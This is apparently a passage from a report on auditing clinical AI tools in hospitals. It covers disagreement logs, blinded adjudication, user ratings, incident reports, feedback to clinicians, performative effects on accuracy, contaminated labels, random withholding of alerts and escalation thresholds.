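An override is a clinician's decision to reject or change the tool's output. If the software prompts the clinician to choose a reason from a short list, with options such as "poor image" or "already treated", auditors can look for patterns. Repeated "poor image" overrides from one ward may point to a faulty X-ray machine. But answering each prompt takes time, and a busy doctor may choose the first option just to dismiss the prompt.

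A disagreement log requires no extra work from clinicians, because the hospital compares the tool's output with the final report. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States, and found that this comparison was the most common way to monitor a tool. It was usually done by hand and after the fact, and most of the projects were not yet in full clinical use. The log includes cases from clinicians who would never press a feedback button, but it doesn't record why they disagreed with the tool. If a radiologist sees a small, long-standing pneumothorax and decides not to mention it, she will appear to have missed it.

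An override or a disagreement doesn't prove that the tool was wrong. Penda's clinicians, for example, sometimes ignored red alerts that experts thought were good advice. A clinician may also be right to reject good general advice because of information the tool doesn't have, such as the patient's earlier refusal of the recommended drug.

Agreement between the tool and the clinician does not prove that the output was right. Both can make the same mistake, especially if the clinician saw the tool's output first. In its example audit of a pneumothorax tool, the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) counts a case as a true negative whenever the tool and the report agree that there is no pneumothorax. This shortcut is reasonable in shadow mode but much riskier once the tool is in use, because the auditors will count a negative output as correct each time a radiologist wrongly accepts it.

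### Turning disagreements into labels

To find out who was right, the hospital needs experts who do not know what either the tool or the clinician concluded. An expert who knows that a respected colleague rejected the output may be inclined to side with the colleague. Blinded adjudication avoids this:

1. The auditors collect the disagreements and mix in a random sample of cases on which the tool and the clinician agreed.
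2. They remove the tool's output, the clinician's conclusion and any reason for an override.
3. Two experts judge each case separately, and a third settles any difference. They can also answer "cannot tell".
4. The auditors then restore the hidden information and count who was right.

Suppose the tool and the clinicians disagree on 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The experts side with the clinicians in 30 of them and with the tool in 15, and cannot decide the other 5. They also review 95 of the 950 cases where the tool and clinicians agreed, and find one in which both were wrong. This sample is a tenth of the agreed cases, so there were probably about 10 shared errors in total.

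If the auditors had treated every disagreement as a tool error, they would have counted 50 tool errors, including at least 15 mistakes that clinicians made, and missed about 10 that the tool and the clinicians made together. They could estimate the shared errors only because they checked a sample of 95. They found one error in that sample, so the estimate is very rough, and the true total could be anything from 1 to about 54.

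The experts read 145 cases instead of 1,000, and each case they settle gets a label. The hospital can use these labels to test the next version of the tool, show the manufacturer what went wrong or give clinicians feedback on their own decisions. Manufacturers may also want to retrain the tool on clinicians' corrections, which is riskier. Difficult cases make up a much larger share of this set than of ordinary work, so auditors have to weight the results, as above, before they quote an accuracy figure.

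The same approach can work for draft notes. The experts can check the tool's version of a sentence and the clinician's edited version against the recording of the consultation, without knowing which is which. This separates factual corrections from changes of style, which counting edits cannot do.

### Ratings inside the software

Many language-model tools let users rate each answer. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, included ratings in an assistant that answers questions about patients' records. Users could also choose a reason for their rating, such as "omission" or "hallucination", and add a comment. The project team sorted this feedback as it came in and reviewed it at monthly meetings.

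*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that the 28 physicians in the pilot rated 5.8% of the answers. After the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students, users rated fewer than 1%. The pilot's physicians were volunteers who knew that the team was studying them, which probably made them more willing to rate answers.

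Feedback rates elsewhere are similar. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant built into the patient record at a US academic medical centre. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed written comments on an ambient scribe in a large US hospital system. The exception is a small trial of an AI agent for genetic analysis, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), in which the researchers asked participants for feedback on every analysis they completed.

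| Tool | Feedback received | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Record assistant, one-month pilot (Griot and colleagues) | 47 ratings of 815 answers | 5.8% |
| Same assistant, five months of routine use (Griot and colleagues) | 190 ratings | Under 1% |
| Record assistant (Unell and colleagues) | Ratings of 1,196 of 74,729 interactions | 1.6% |
| Ambient scribe (Dai and colleagues) | Comments on 467 of 50,123 consultations | 0.9% |
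| Genetic analysis agent, feedback requested (*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*) | Feedback forms compared with the number of conversations | 67–100%, depending on the user |

The last row suggests that clinicians will give feedback if someone expects it of them, though the data comes from a handful of people in a study. A hospital could hardly ask for a form after each of 75,000 interactions, but it could ask for one after a random 2% of them. That would produce about as many ratings as the US record assistant received, and a much fairer sample.

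Voluntary feedback comes from a minority of users who aren't typical of the rest. Of the 470 physicians who used the ambient scribe, 55 sent comments, and one of them sent 151. Complaints about sleep medicine made up 17% of the safety-related comments, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so many. At the US academic medical centre, resident doctors used the assistant often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it far more often.

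Ratings are also hard to interpret. In Brussels, one physician reported a hallucination because the assistant had said that colleagues were considering palliative care, which the physician said was true but did not appear in the notes. Another gave a positive rating, then complained that the assistant had got a surgical procedure wrong. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians rated 75 of 208 AI summaries of patients' records as negative. Their comments ranged from "too long" to reports of invented information, so a thumbs down alone does not show whether a patient was at risk.

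Unell and colleagues found further evidence that ratings depend on the user. They trained a model to predict which answers users would reject. It had an AUC of about 0.62 when given only the text of the question, and 0.72 when also given the user's profession and department and which language model had answered. They suggest using such predictions to trigger extra checks or to stop the assistant from answering. But because the model predicts dissatisfaction, a hospital that relied on it could let through wrong answers that users tend to like.

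A steady share of negative ratings is therefore weak evidence that an assistant's error rate is steady. Suppose 500 of an assistant's 10,000 answers contain a serious error. Users give a thumbs down to 10% of those and a thumbs up to 0.5% of the good answers, so the team receives 50 negative ratings and about 48 positive ones. A year later, 1,000 of 10,000 answers contain a serious error, but users are tired of reporting them and mark only 5%. The team now receives 50 negative ratings and 45 positive ones, almost the same as before, although the number of errors has doubled.

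Ratings are more useful as leads to investigate. In the Brussels pilot, a complaint about a missing result led the team to pathology reports that the system had not indexed correctly. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how a team dealt with 107 comments about an agent that writes notes and prepares entries in the patient's chart. When clinicians complained that the agent attributed remarks to the wrong person, the team changed its speech recognition provider, and those complaints fell significantly.

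Error reports about the agent fell from 79% of feedback in September to 30% in December. The agent may have improved, but clinicians may also have stopped reporting errors they had learned to correct themselves. The team would need to check a random sample of the agent's output to distinguish between these explanations. Griot and colleagues also suggest this kind of check for their own assistant.

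### Incident reports

An incident report describes an event that harmed a patient or could have. It usually contains much more detail than a rating, and hospitals already have staff to investigate it. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes how Duke Health in North Carolina added an AI flag to its existing reporting system. A clinician who specialises in AI events and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual review of flagged reports. They work with the two people accountable for the tool, one for its clinical use and one for the model. The reviewer records the severity, cause and remedy. Complaints that do not involve safety, such as those about an awkward workflow, go into a separate database.

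Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) reports that other health systems are introducing similar flags. A flag takes little effort to add, but it works only if the reporter realises that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues note that staff are not always aware of the AI in their workflow, and that patients, who are often the first to notice harm, usually cannot see the AI.

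Incident reports miss many problems even when AI is not involved. US hospitals fail to capture about half of all events that harm patients, according to a federal study cited in Patient Safety Learning's *Our patients deserve better safety reporting. AI could be the answer* (2026). In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a Swiss survey about problems with electronic records, physicians preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors rather than use formal channels. Telling a colleague may help that person avoid the same mistake, but it doesn't inform the people who could fix the software.

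The number of AI-related incidents that go unreported is unclear. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives one reason it is hard to estimate. Doctors who find a triage tool useless may just ignore it, and people don't usually think of uselessness as a reportable fault. The number of reports is also hard to interpret without knowing how often clinicians use the tool. Ten reports about a tool used 1,000 times are more worrying than ten about a tool used a million times.

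The Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data* gives Pennsylvania's definition of a near miss as an incident that someone intercepts or corrects before it reaches the patient. By that definition, a doctor who deletes a wrong dose from a draft note has dealt with a near miss. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, has asked clinicians to report near misses involving AI as well as errors and malfunctions, but few doctors will fill in a form every time they correct a note. Hospitals can count routine corrections from the tool's logs and ask for a formal report when an error was dangerous, nearly got through or keeps coming back.

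A useful report also needs the right details. *From model failure to system harm* recommends recording details such as the tool's version, its input and output, what the user did next and whether the problem has happened before. Few clinicians would know all of this. The Swiss researchers suggest a reporting button inside the patient record that attaches a screenshot and technical data, and an AI tool could add its version and output in the same way.

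People who report incidents also need to hear what came of their reports. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* lists limited feedback, along with workload and a culture of blame, among the reasons nurses under-report. The staff who handle reports may have little time to reply. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* found that they are often unit managers with many other duties, and that some compile statistics by hand because the software works so badly. Even a two-line message giving the cause and the remedy would show the reporter that someone had read the report.

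### Case-review meetings

UK radiology departments hold regular "events and learning meetings", and the RCR advises them to discuss AI errors there. Staff at a meeting can bring up things that no log contains. In the RCR's hypothetical case, for example, the radiographer had assumed that the tool would flag a child's brain bleed. After discussing the case, the department changed its system so that every child's head scan went to the top of the list.

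Meetings don't show how common a problem is, because people choose the cases they remember or find interesting. The radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed also said it was difficult to get their colleagues to record AI errors consistently, since this added to their work. The organiser can correct for this by adding a few random cases from the adjudicated disagreements. Some of those should be cases in which the tool was right and the clinician was wrong, or clinicians may overestimate how often the tool fails.

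If the software is at fault, the hospital also has to tell the manufacturer. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals and manufacturers to agree on how to do this, with the tool's clinical lead taking part. The RCR suggests asking manufacturers how they investigate false alarms and missed cases, and whether they collect incidents from all their customers and report the results back. If they don't, each hospital may have to discover the same fault itself.

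### From audit to clinician

Researchers have studied feedback to clinicians far more thoroughly than feedback about AI tools. The Cochrane review *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, March 2025) covers 292 randomised trials in which clinicians received measurements of their own practice. Most of the clinicians were doctors, and the trials most often dealt with prescribing or ordering tests.

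The main analysis compared feedback with no feedback in 177 of the studies and found a median improvement of 2.7 percentage points. If 60% of patients had been getting the recommended treatment, for example, feedback would typically raise this to about 63%. A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and another quarter showed a gain of 8.6 points or more. When the reviewers pooled the results and gave larger studies more weight, the average gain was 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.2. This average is higher than the median partly because a minority of the effects were large. The reviewers had moderate certainty in the pooled result, and they judged 39% of the studies to have a high risk of bias.

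Feedback had larger effects when clinicians had more room to improve and when it came with other help, such as training. After allowing for both of these, the reviewers found larger effects when:

- the data described the individual clinician rather than the team
- the feedback compared the clinician with top performers or a benchmark (comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference)
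- a local champion whom the clinician already knew took part
- the delivery was interactive, for example a conversation as well as a written report
- someone helped the clinician to work with the feedback
- the clinician received an action plan with specific advice

The reviewers expected repeated feedback to work better than a single report, but the trials that repeated it had smaller effects. This does not show that repetition does harm, because the reviewers were comparing different trials, which had not been randomly assigned to repeat the feedback. Researchers may have chosen repetition for habits that are especially hard to change, or sent a brief automated report every month where others held one long meeting. To measure the effect of repetition, a trial would have to give the same feedback once to some clinicians and several times to others.

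The same caution applies to most of the listed features because the evidence for them also comes mainly from comparing different trials. The evidence for peer comparison is stronger because some trials directly tested feedback with and without it. Direct tests also supported designs that help clinicians identify the most important problems and act on them.

### Feedback on how clinicians use AI

The trials in the Cochrane review tested feedback on clinical practice in general, so applying their results to the use of AI tools is an inference. Even the 2026 edition, *Audit and feedback*, includes evidence only up to June 2020, and most hospitals have introduced their language-model tools since then.

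Using an AI tool also differs from prescribing, where feedback normally has a clear direction, such as fewer unnecessary antibiotics. Clinicians should follow the tool's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so a higher acceptance rate is not always better.

Suppose two doctors each receive 50 alerts, and experts later judge 40 of each doctor's alerts correct and 10 wrong. The first doctor follows 38 of the correct alerts and 8 of the wrong ones. The second follows 34 of the correct alerts and 2 of the wrong ones. The first doctor has a higher acceptance rate (92% versus 72%) but also makes more wrong decisions (10 versus 8). Useful feedback would show each doctor the actual cases in which they followed a wrong alert or dismissed a correct one. The first doctor needs to check alerts more carefully before following them, and the second needs to know which correct alerts she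 dismissed.

Data on individual clinicians, which the Cochrane review favours, can be unreliable when a condition is rare. At a hospital with one pneumothorax a day and ten radiologists, each radiologist sees about 36 cases a year. A radiologist who misses 10% of cases in the long run could easily miss anywhere from one to seven in a given year, so the one ranked first might just have been lucky. Hospitals would do better to compare individuals on frequent decisions, such as how they respond to false alarms, and to discuss rare misses case by case.

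Clinicians also need to know the audit's findings about the tool. The RCR advises departments to look for patterns in a tool's errors and cover them in staff training. A doctor can act on specific advice, such as "check deformed hips yourself, because the tool is wrong on half of them", more easily than on a general warning or an overall figure such as "the tool is 97.5% accurate".

A hospital could test whether such feedback works by randomly choosing half its clinicians to get individual feedback straight away and giving it to the other half six months later. Experts who did not know each clinician's group would then judge how often each group followed wrong advice and rejected good advice.

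## When a tool changes the data used to judge it

An audit compares a tool's output with patients' outcomes, but the output can change those outcomes. If a deterioration alert brings a doctor to the bedside and she prevents a cardiac arrest, the record shows an alert followed by no arrest, just as it would for a false alarm. This is a performative effect, because the alert changed the outcome. Such effects can make a useful tool look inaccurate and a harmful one look accurate, and they get stronger as clinicians follow the tool more closely.

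### A useful alert that looks inaccurate

Suppose a hospital runs a deterioration alert in shadow mode on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 deteriorate. The tool flags 200 patients, including 80 of the 100. The hospital then lets staff see the alerts for the next 1,000 patients, who are just like the first. Staff treat the flagged patients, and treatment prevents half of the 80 deteriorations that would otherwise have occurred among them.

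| | Shadow mode | Alerts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, did not deteriorate | 780 | 780 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80 / 100 = 80% | 40 / 60 = 67% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 80 / 200 = 40% | 40 / 200 = 20% |

Forty fewer patients deteriorated, but the tool would look worse in an audit. If better treatment prevented nine in ten of the flagged events, measured sensitivity would fall further, to 29%, and positive predictive value to 4%.

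*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a tool that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond to a warning with fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure does not fall to a dangerous level, and the tool appears to have overestimated the risk. Clinicians may then lose trust in it and stop using it.

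The second column of the table could also describe a tool that had got worse. If the second group of patients had been healthier, with only 60 of them about to deteriorate, and the tool had flagged 40 of those 60, every number would be the same. To tell the two situations apart, auditors need to know how staff responded to the alerts. If staff ignored most of them, prevention cannot explain the fall. If staff acted on nearly all of them, Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that the poor figures could be a sign of success.

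A control chart that takes its baseline from shadow mode will probably signal an alarm soon after the hospital makes the alerts visible and staff start responding to them, however well the tool works. The hospital can then set a new baseline, but it will depend on how staff respond. If a ward loses its rapid response team, for example, fewer patients will get treatment in time and the tool will seem to improve.

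### Predictions that come true because people act on them

The opposite can happen when clinicians use a prediction to decide whom not to treat. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to give it only to patients who are likely to survive for six months. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and correctly predicts worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit while continuing to treat those who don't.

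Some invented numbers show what an audit would find.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Six-month survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model looks better because the gap between the two groups has widened. In their own calculations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that a harmful policy could raise the AUC by more than 0.1, and that such policies did not require extreme treatment effects.

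What a change in AUC means therefore depends on how the hospital uses the predictions and whom it treated before.

| Use of the tool | Earlier practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
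| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row and the deterioration alert in the last, since the alert's AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.75 while patients benefited. Few hospitals could apply the table directly to their own results, because it assumes that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into only two groups, and that the mix of patients has stayed the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for working out afterwards whether a tool that a hospital introduced without a proper trial did harm.

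They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction cannot have improved treatment decisions. If it had changed treatment in a way that affected outcomes, those outcomes would no longer match the original predictions. For example, patients flagged by the deterioration alert had an average risk of 40% before staff could see the alerts and 20% afterwards. A hospital that requires such a tool's calibration to stay stable is in effect requiring that the tool not change outcomes.

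*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can also be self-fulfilling without changing the outcome. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient would have died even with treatment. The prediction did no harm in this case, but nobody can tell from the death whether the prediction was right.

### Reference standards that echo the tool

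A tool that detects an existing condition largely avoids these problems, because later treatment cannot change what an X-ray showed. The weak point in evaluating such a tool is the reference standard, which often comes from clinicians who have seen the tool's output.

The pneumothorax tool in the earlier audit example flagged 90 of 100 cases, along with 495 X-rays of patients without the condition. In shadow mode, the radiologists reported 94 cases, and the tool had flagged 86 of them. An auditor who took the reports as the truth would calculate a sensitivity of 91%, close to the real figure of 90%.

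Now suppose the radiologists can see the flags. They report all 90 real cases that the tool flagged, overlook 4 of the 8 unflagged cases that they would have found on their own, and accept 20 false flags. Their reports now list 114 cases, of which the tool flagged 110, so its measured sensitivity rises to 96% even though the tool hasn't changed. The radiologists find 94 real cases but also diagnose 20 people who don't have the condition, and the audit counts those 20 diagnoses as successes for the tool.

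A tool can also distort its measured accuracy by influencing who gets a definitive test, which statisticians call verification bias. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the tool flags 80 of them. Every flagged patient gets a CT scan, but only one in ten of the others does. The scans confirm 80 flagged cases and 2 unflagged ones, so the tool's sensitivity appears to be 98% when it is actually 80%.

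*A global log for medical AI* (2025) provides some evidence that testing is more frequent after alarms. For BEACON, a tool that predicts respiratory failure, testing frequency was 74% in the four hours after an alarm and 60% in randomly chosen periods. Staff may have ordered tests because of the alarm, or they may have noticed that the patient was getting worse. BEACON's predictions also rely partly on how recently staff ordered laboratory tests, which is a sign that they are worried, so its alarms could change the inputs to its next prediction.

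Some outcomes that tools predict are themselves clinical decisions. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tool that predicts unplanned readmission. If a patient the tool rated high risk comes to the emergency department, that rating may make staff more likely to readmit her.

### Retraining on records the tool has influenced

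If a hospital retrains a tool on such records, the next version reproduces the distortion. In the deterioration example, flagged patients now appear to have a risk of only 20%. If the hospital keeps an alert threshold of 30%, the retrained tool may not flag these patients. Staff will then not treat them early, and early treatment will no longer prevent the 40 events.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the self-fulfilling version of this problem using records of 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10% of whom died. When the model wrongly predicted a patient's death, the simulation could change the record from "survived" to "died", as if doctors had believed the prediction and given only palliative care. The researchers then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

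The false labels can quickly outnumber the true ones. The researchers set the model's initial false positive rate at 20%, so among 1,000 patients of whom 100 die, it wrongly flags 180 of the 900 survivors. If doctors follow every prediction, the new records show 280 deaths, including 180 patients who would have lived.

When doctors followed every prediction, the false positive rate kept rising as the researchers updated the model. An auditor who tracked only the AUC would have missed this. The AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, even as more and more of those who should have survived scored above the alert threshold.

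Without feedback, a model that the researchers updated every year did much better than one they never updated, but with feedback it did worse. Retraining on only the past year's records, which earlier research had recommended as the quickest way to adapt to change, was one of the worst methods. False positives rose more slowly when the researchers kept the original training data or when doctors sometimes ignored the model.

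The best fix that Adam and colleagues tested was to discard every new record that the model had flagged. This worked almost as well as removing only the false labels, which a real hospital could not identify. But it also discards most of the new examples of patients who really were dying. The researchers describe their simulation as a worst-case analysis, and real doctors do not give up on every patient with a poor prediction.

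Vaid and colleagues later simulated how tools affect each other, using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results:

- A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining.
- A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers built it after a model for acute kidney injury had been in use.
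- When both models were in use at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The second result means a hospital can't assume its records are clean just because a tool is new, because other tools may already have changed which patients got treatment.

Balcarcel and colleagues give another, more recent hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital does not offer ECMO when the chance is below 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. After several years of this policy, the hospital retrains the model, which now predicts that such patients have no chance of survival. ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital cannot learn this from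 records of patients who went without it.

Never retraining a tool isn't safe either, because patients and clinical practice change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Researchers could also study patients whom doctors treated even though the tool predicted a poor outcome. Both approaches leave less data to learn from, and they require the hospital to know which predictions influenced which decisions. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking this promptly.

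### Remedies for contaminated labels

Auditors get an independent human reading if clinicians record their conclusion before they see the tool's output. If this takes 15 seconds for each of 100 X-rays a day, it adds 25 minutes of work to the department's day. Recording a conclusion first may be impractical in an emergency, when the tool is useful only if its warning comes before the clinician's reading. A hospital can reduce the extra work by asking clinicians to do this for a random sample of cases. Even then, clinicians who know that a tool will check their work may look less carefully than they would without it.

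Blinded readers can review the diagnoses later. In the pneumothorax example, an expert who could not see the flags would probably reject most of the 20 false diagnoses. This review takes an expert's time, and a patient's record often reveals the tool's output. A CT scan ten minutes after an ordinary X-ray suggests that the tool flagged the X-ray, so auditors may need to show the expert only the original image.

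Neither remedy works for outcomes that treatment has changed. If a patient stayed well after an alert, an expert reading her record cannot tell whether she would have deteriorated without the alert. To estimate that, a hospital needs to know what happens to similar patients when staff do not act on an alert.

### Remedies for changed outcomes

A shadow period before the tool is introduced provides this information without taking anything away from patients, apart from the delay. Repeating it later means hiding the alerts from everyone for a time, which in the deterioration example would lead to 40 more events per 1,000 patients. The hospital would also be comparing different periods, so a bad winter could distort the result. Running a new version in shadow mode while the old one stays in use avoids this harm, but the outcomes still reflect the old version's alerts.

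Random withholding solves the problem of timing. The software calculates every score as usual but hides a random 10% of alerts from staff. Out of 200 alerts, it would hide 20, and about 8 of those 20 patients would deteriorate. Each hidden alert represents ten alerts in total, so the auditors estimate that 80 flagged patients would have deteriorated without the alerts, and recover the true sensitivity of 80%. They can also compare patients whose alerts were hidden with patients whose alerts were shown to find out whether the alerts help.

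Twenty hidden alerts are too few for a reliable answer. The hospital would have to hide about 50 alerts to distinguish a 40% event rate from a 20% one with the same error rates as in the earlier sample-size calculations, and that would take about 2,500 patients. About 10 patients would deteriorate because their alerts were hidden.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster-randomised trial, in which some clinicians or wards get the tool and others don't. This is the best way to find out whether a tool benefits patients, but it is expensive and slow. Balcarcel and colleagues note that a model may be out of date by the time the results appear.

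Causal adjustment uses ordinary records instead. Suppose 100 of the 200 flagged patients are severely ill. Without treatment, their risk would be 60% and the other 100 patients' risk would be 20%, for an average of 40%. Doctors treat 80 of the severely ill patients and 50 of the others.

| Flagged patients | Number | Untreated | Untreated who deteriorated | Each untreated patient stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
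| Severely ill | 100 | 20 | 12 | 5 patients |
| Less ill | 100 | 50 | 10 | 2 patients |

If the auditors count events only among untreated patients, they get 22 out of 70, or 31%. This is too low because doctors left mostly the less ill patients untreated. Weighting each untreated patient by the number of patients they represent gives the correct rate, (12 × 5 + 10 × 2) / 200 = 40%.

This weighting works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' risk. If doctors treated patients because they "looked grey" and nobody wrote that down, the weights will be wrong, and the auditors will have no way to check. The method also fails if doctors treat every severely ill patient, because no similar untreated patients remain to represent them. A more accurate tool makes this second failure more likely, because doctors have more reason to follow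 it.

Feng and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations of a readmission tool. After seeing the predicted risk, a clinician either schedules a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. They compared CUSUM charts that used ordinary records with charts that used data from patients whose follow-up was decided at random. Random assignment is a stronger intervention than hiding alerts, since a doctor who doesn't see an alert can still treat the patient. The randomisation was weighted towards the option the tool recommended, so most patients would still have got it.

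A chart that made no adjustment was the quickest to signal an alarm when the tool got worse for every patient, but among the slowest in other situations. It was quick in the first case partly because the tool's measured positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians started using it.

The best adjusted charts checked whether the tool's predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients. Randomisation made little difference to these charts, so Feng and colleagues considered ordinary records a reasonable choice for the readmission tool. Such a chart is harder to interpret than one that tracks sensitivity, and it may raise an alarm about a tool that was badly calibrated from the start. The simulations also assumed that the records captured what influenced clinicians' decisions, so they do not show how well the method would work in a hospital where the records omit some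 of those influences.

### Is it ethical to withhold alerts?

The objection to random withholding is that the hospital deliberately keeps a warning that a patient is in danger from the people who could help her. She gains nothing from this and probably doesn't know about it. Adam and colleagues also doubt that clinicians would accept randomised decisions, because two similar patients could get different predictions and clinicians might stop trusting the tool.

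One reply is that the hospital often doesn't know whether the alerts help. The Kenyan trial of Penda's alerts, for example, found no clear improvement in patients' outcomes. False alarms can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics or distract staff from sicker patients. This reply is convincing when a tool is new but gets weaker as evidence of benefit builds up.

When an alert is withheld, nurses still check the patient, and doctors can still act on what they see, as they did before the hospital bought the tool. But staff who have worked with alerts for two years may now assume that a patient without one is probably fine. Withholding an alert could then leave the patient worse off than if the tool had never existed, so the hospital would at least have to warn staff that some alerts will not appear.

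The strongest reply is that failing to measure a tool can also harm patients. Suppose the deterioration tool's true sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, and nobody notices because the measured figure was already low. Staff then prevent 30 events per 1,000 patients instead of 40. Over 2,500 patients, the decline leads to 25 extra events, while withholding alerts leads to about 10. Withholding is therefore better only if such a decline is fairly likely and the hospital would act on it. The patients who bear the risk are also not the ones who benefit, which is a good reason to involve an ethics committee and tell patients about the practice.

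A hospital can reduce the harm by withholding only alerts that barely cross the threshold, where the benefit is least certain. It would then learn little about how the tool performs on the sickest patients. It could also delay some alerts by an hour instead of hiding them, but the effect of a short delay may be too small to measure.

Random withholding is easiest to justify when a hospital first introduces a tool. If it can't train every ward at once, it can randomly choose the order in which wards get the tool and compare those that have it with those still waiting, without taking alerts away from anyone who already had them. Once good trials have shown that an alert prevents deaths, hiding it just to get unbiased accuracy figures is very hard to defend. The hospital should then rely on causal adjustment and accept a less certain estimate.

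## Who acts on an audit finding, and how

An audit can reveal a fault that nobody is responsible for fixing. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports interviews with 21 experts about who should look after an AI tool once it is in use. Many were unsure and pointed to someone else. Some suggested the hospital's IT department but doubted that it had the time. One interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

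An escalation threshold is a value, set in advance, at which a named person must act. If a hospital decides what counts as a bad result only after seeing the result, people who like the tool can usually find a reason to delay action.

### Thresholds and named people

At Stanford, Keyes and colleagues write a monitoring plan for each tool. For each measure of system integrity, performance or impact, the plan gives the review date, the person responsible for acting on a change and the action to take. The table below shows what a plan might contain for the pneumothorax tool in the earlier examples, at a hospital that takes 700 chest X-rays a week. The thresholds and job titles are invented.

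| Measure | Review | Escalation threshold | Who acts | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays that never reach the tool | Daily | More than 5% | IT lead | Repair the connection and tell radiologists which X-rays the tool did not check |
| X-rays flagged | Weekly | 60 or more (the usual number is 41) | Radiology lead | Review the flagged X-rays within two working days |
| Sensitivity | After 85 confirmed cases or 12 months | 71 or fewer of 85 cases detected | Radiology lead | Look for a pattern in the missed cases and warn users |
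| Time from X-ray to treatment | Every six months | No shorter than before the tool arrived | Clinical director | Decide whether to keep the tool |

Thresholds copied from elsewhere may not suit the hospital. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests, as an example, an alert when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.25 or when accuracy differs by more than 10% between subgroups. The PSI measures how far the mix of patients has moved from a baseline:

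- PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ), where eᵢ is group i's share of patients at baseline and aᵢ is its share now

If half of a hospital's patients were over 65 at baseline, a PSI based on two age groups, over 65 and everyone else, would not reach 0.25 until about 74% were over 65. The tool could become inaccurate long before then. The subgroup rule can be too sensitive. With 50 patients in each group and a true accuracy of 90% in both, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 10 points in measured accuracy about 7% of the time, and repeated comparisons would produce more false alarms.

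### Confirming a finding and tracing its cause

Suppose the pneumothorax tool flags 72 X-rays in one week. The radiology lead first checks the count, because it would also rise if a system sent some X-rays twice. She then reviews the 72 X-rays and finds 7 with a pneumothorax, about the usual number. The extra flags are therefore false alarms.

To find the cause, she can break the flags down by machine, ward, date and software version. She can also run a fixed set of old X-rays through the tool again. If the results differ from last time, the software has probably changed. If they are the same, the cause probably lies elsewhere. The main possibilities leave different traces:

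- A fault in the data feed usually starts suddenly and affects one source, such as one scanner or one laboratory test.
- A change in patient mix is often gradual. The overall flag rate moves, but the tool performs as before within each age group or ward.
- A new version of the tool changes results at every site on the day it arrives.
- A change in clinicians' behaviour alters overrides or disagreements while the tool's output on the old X-rays stays the same.

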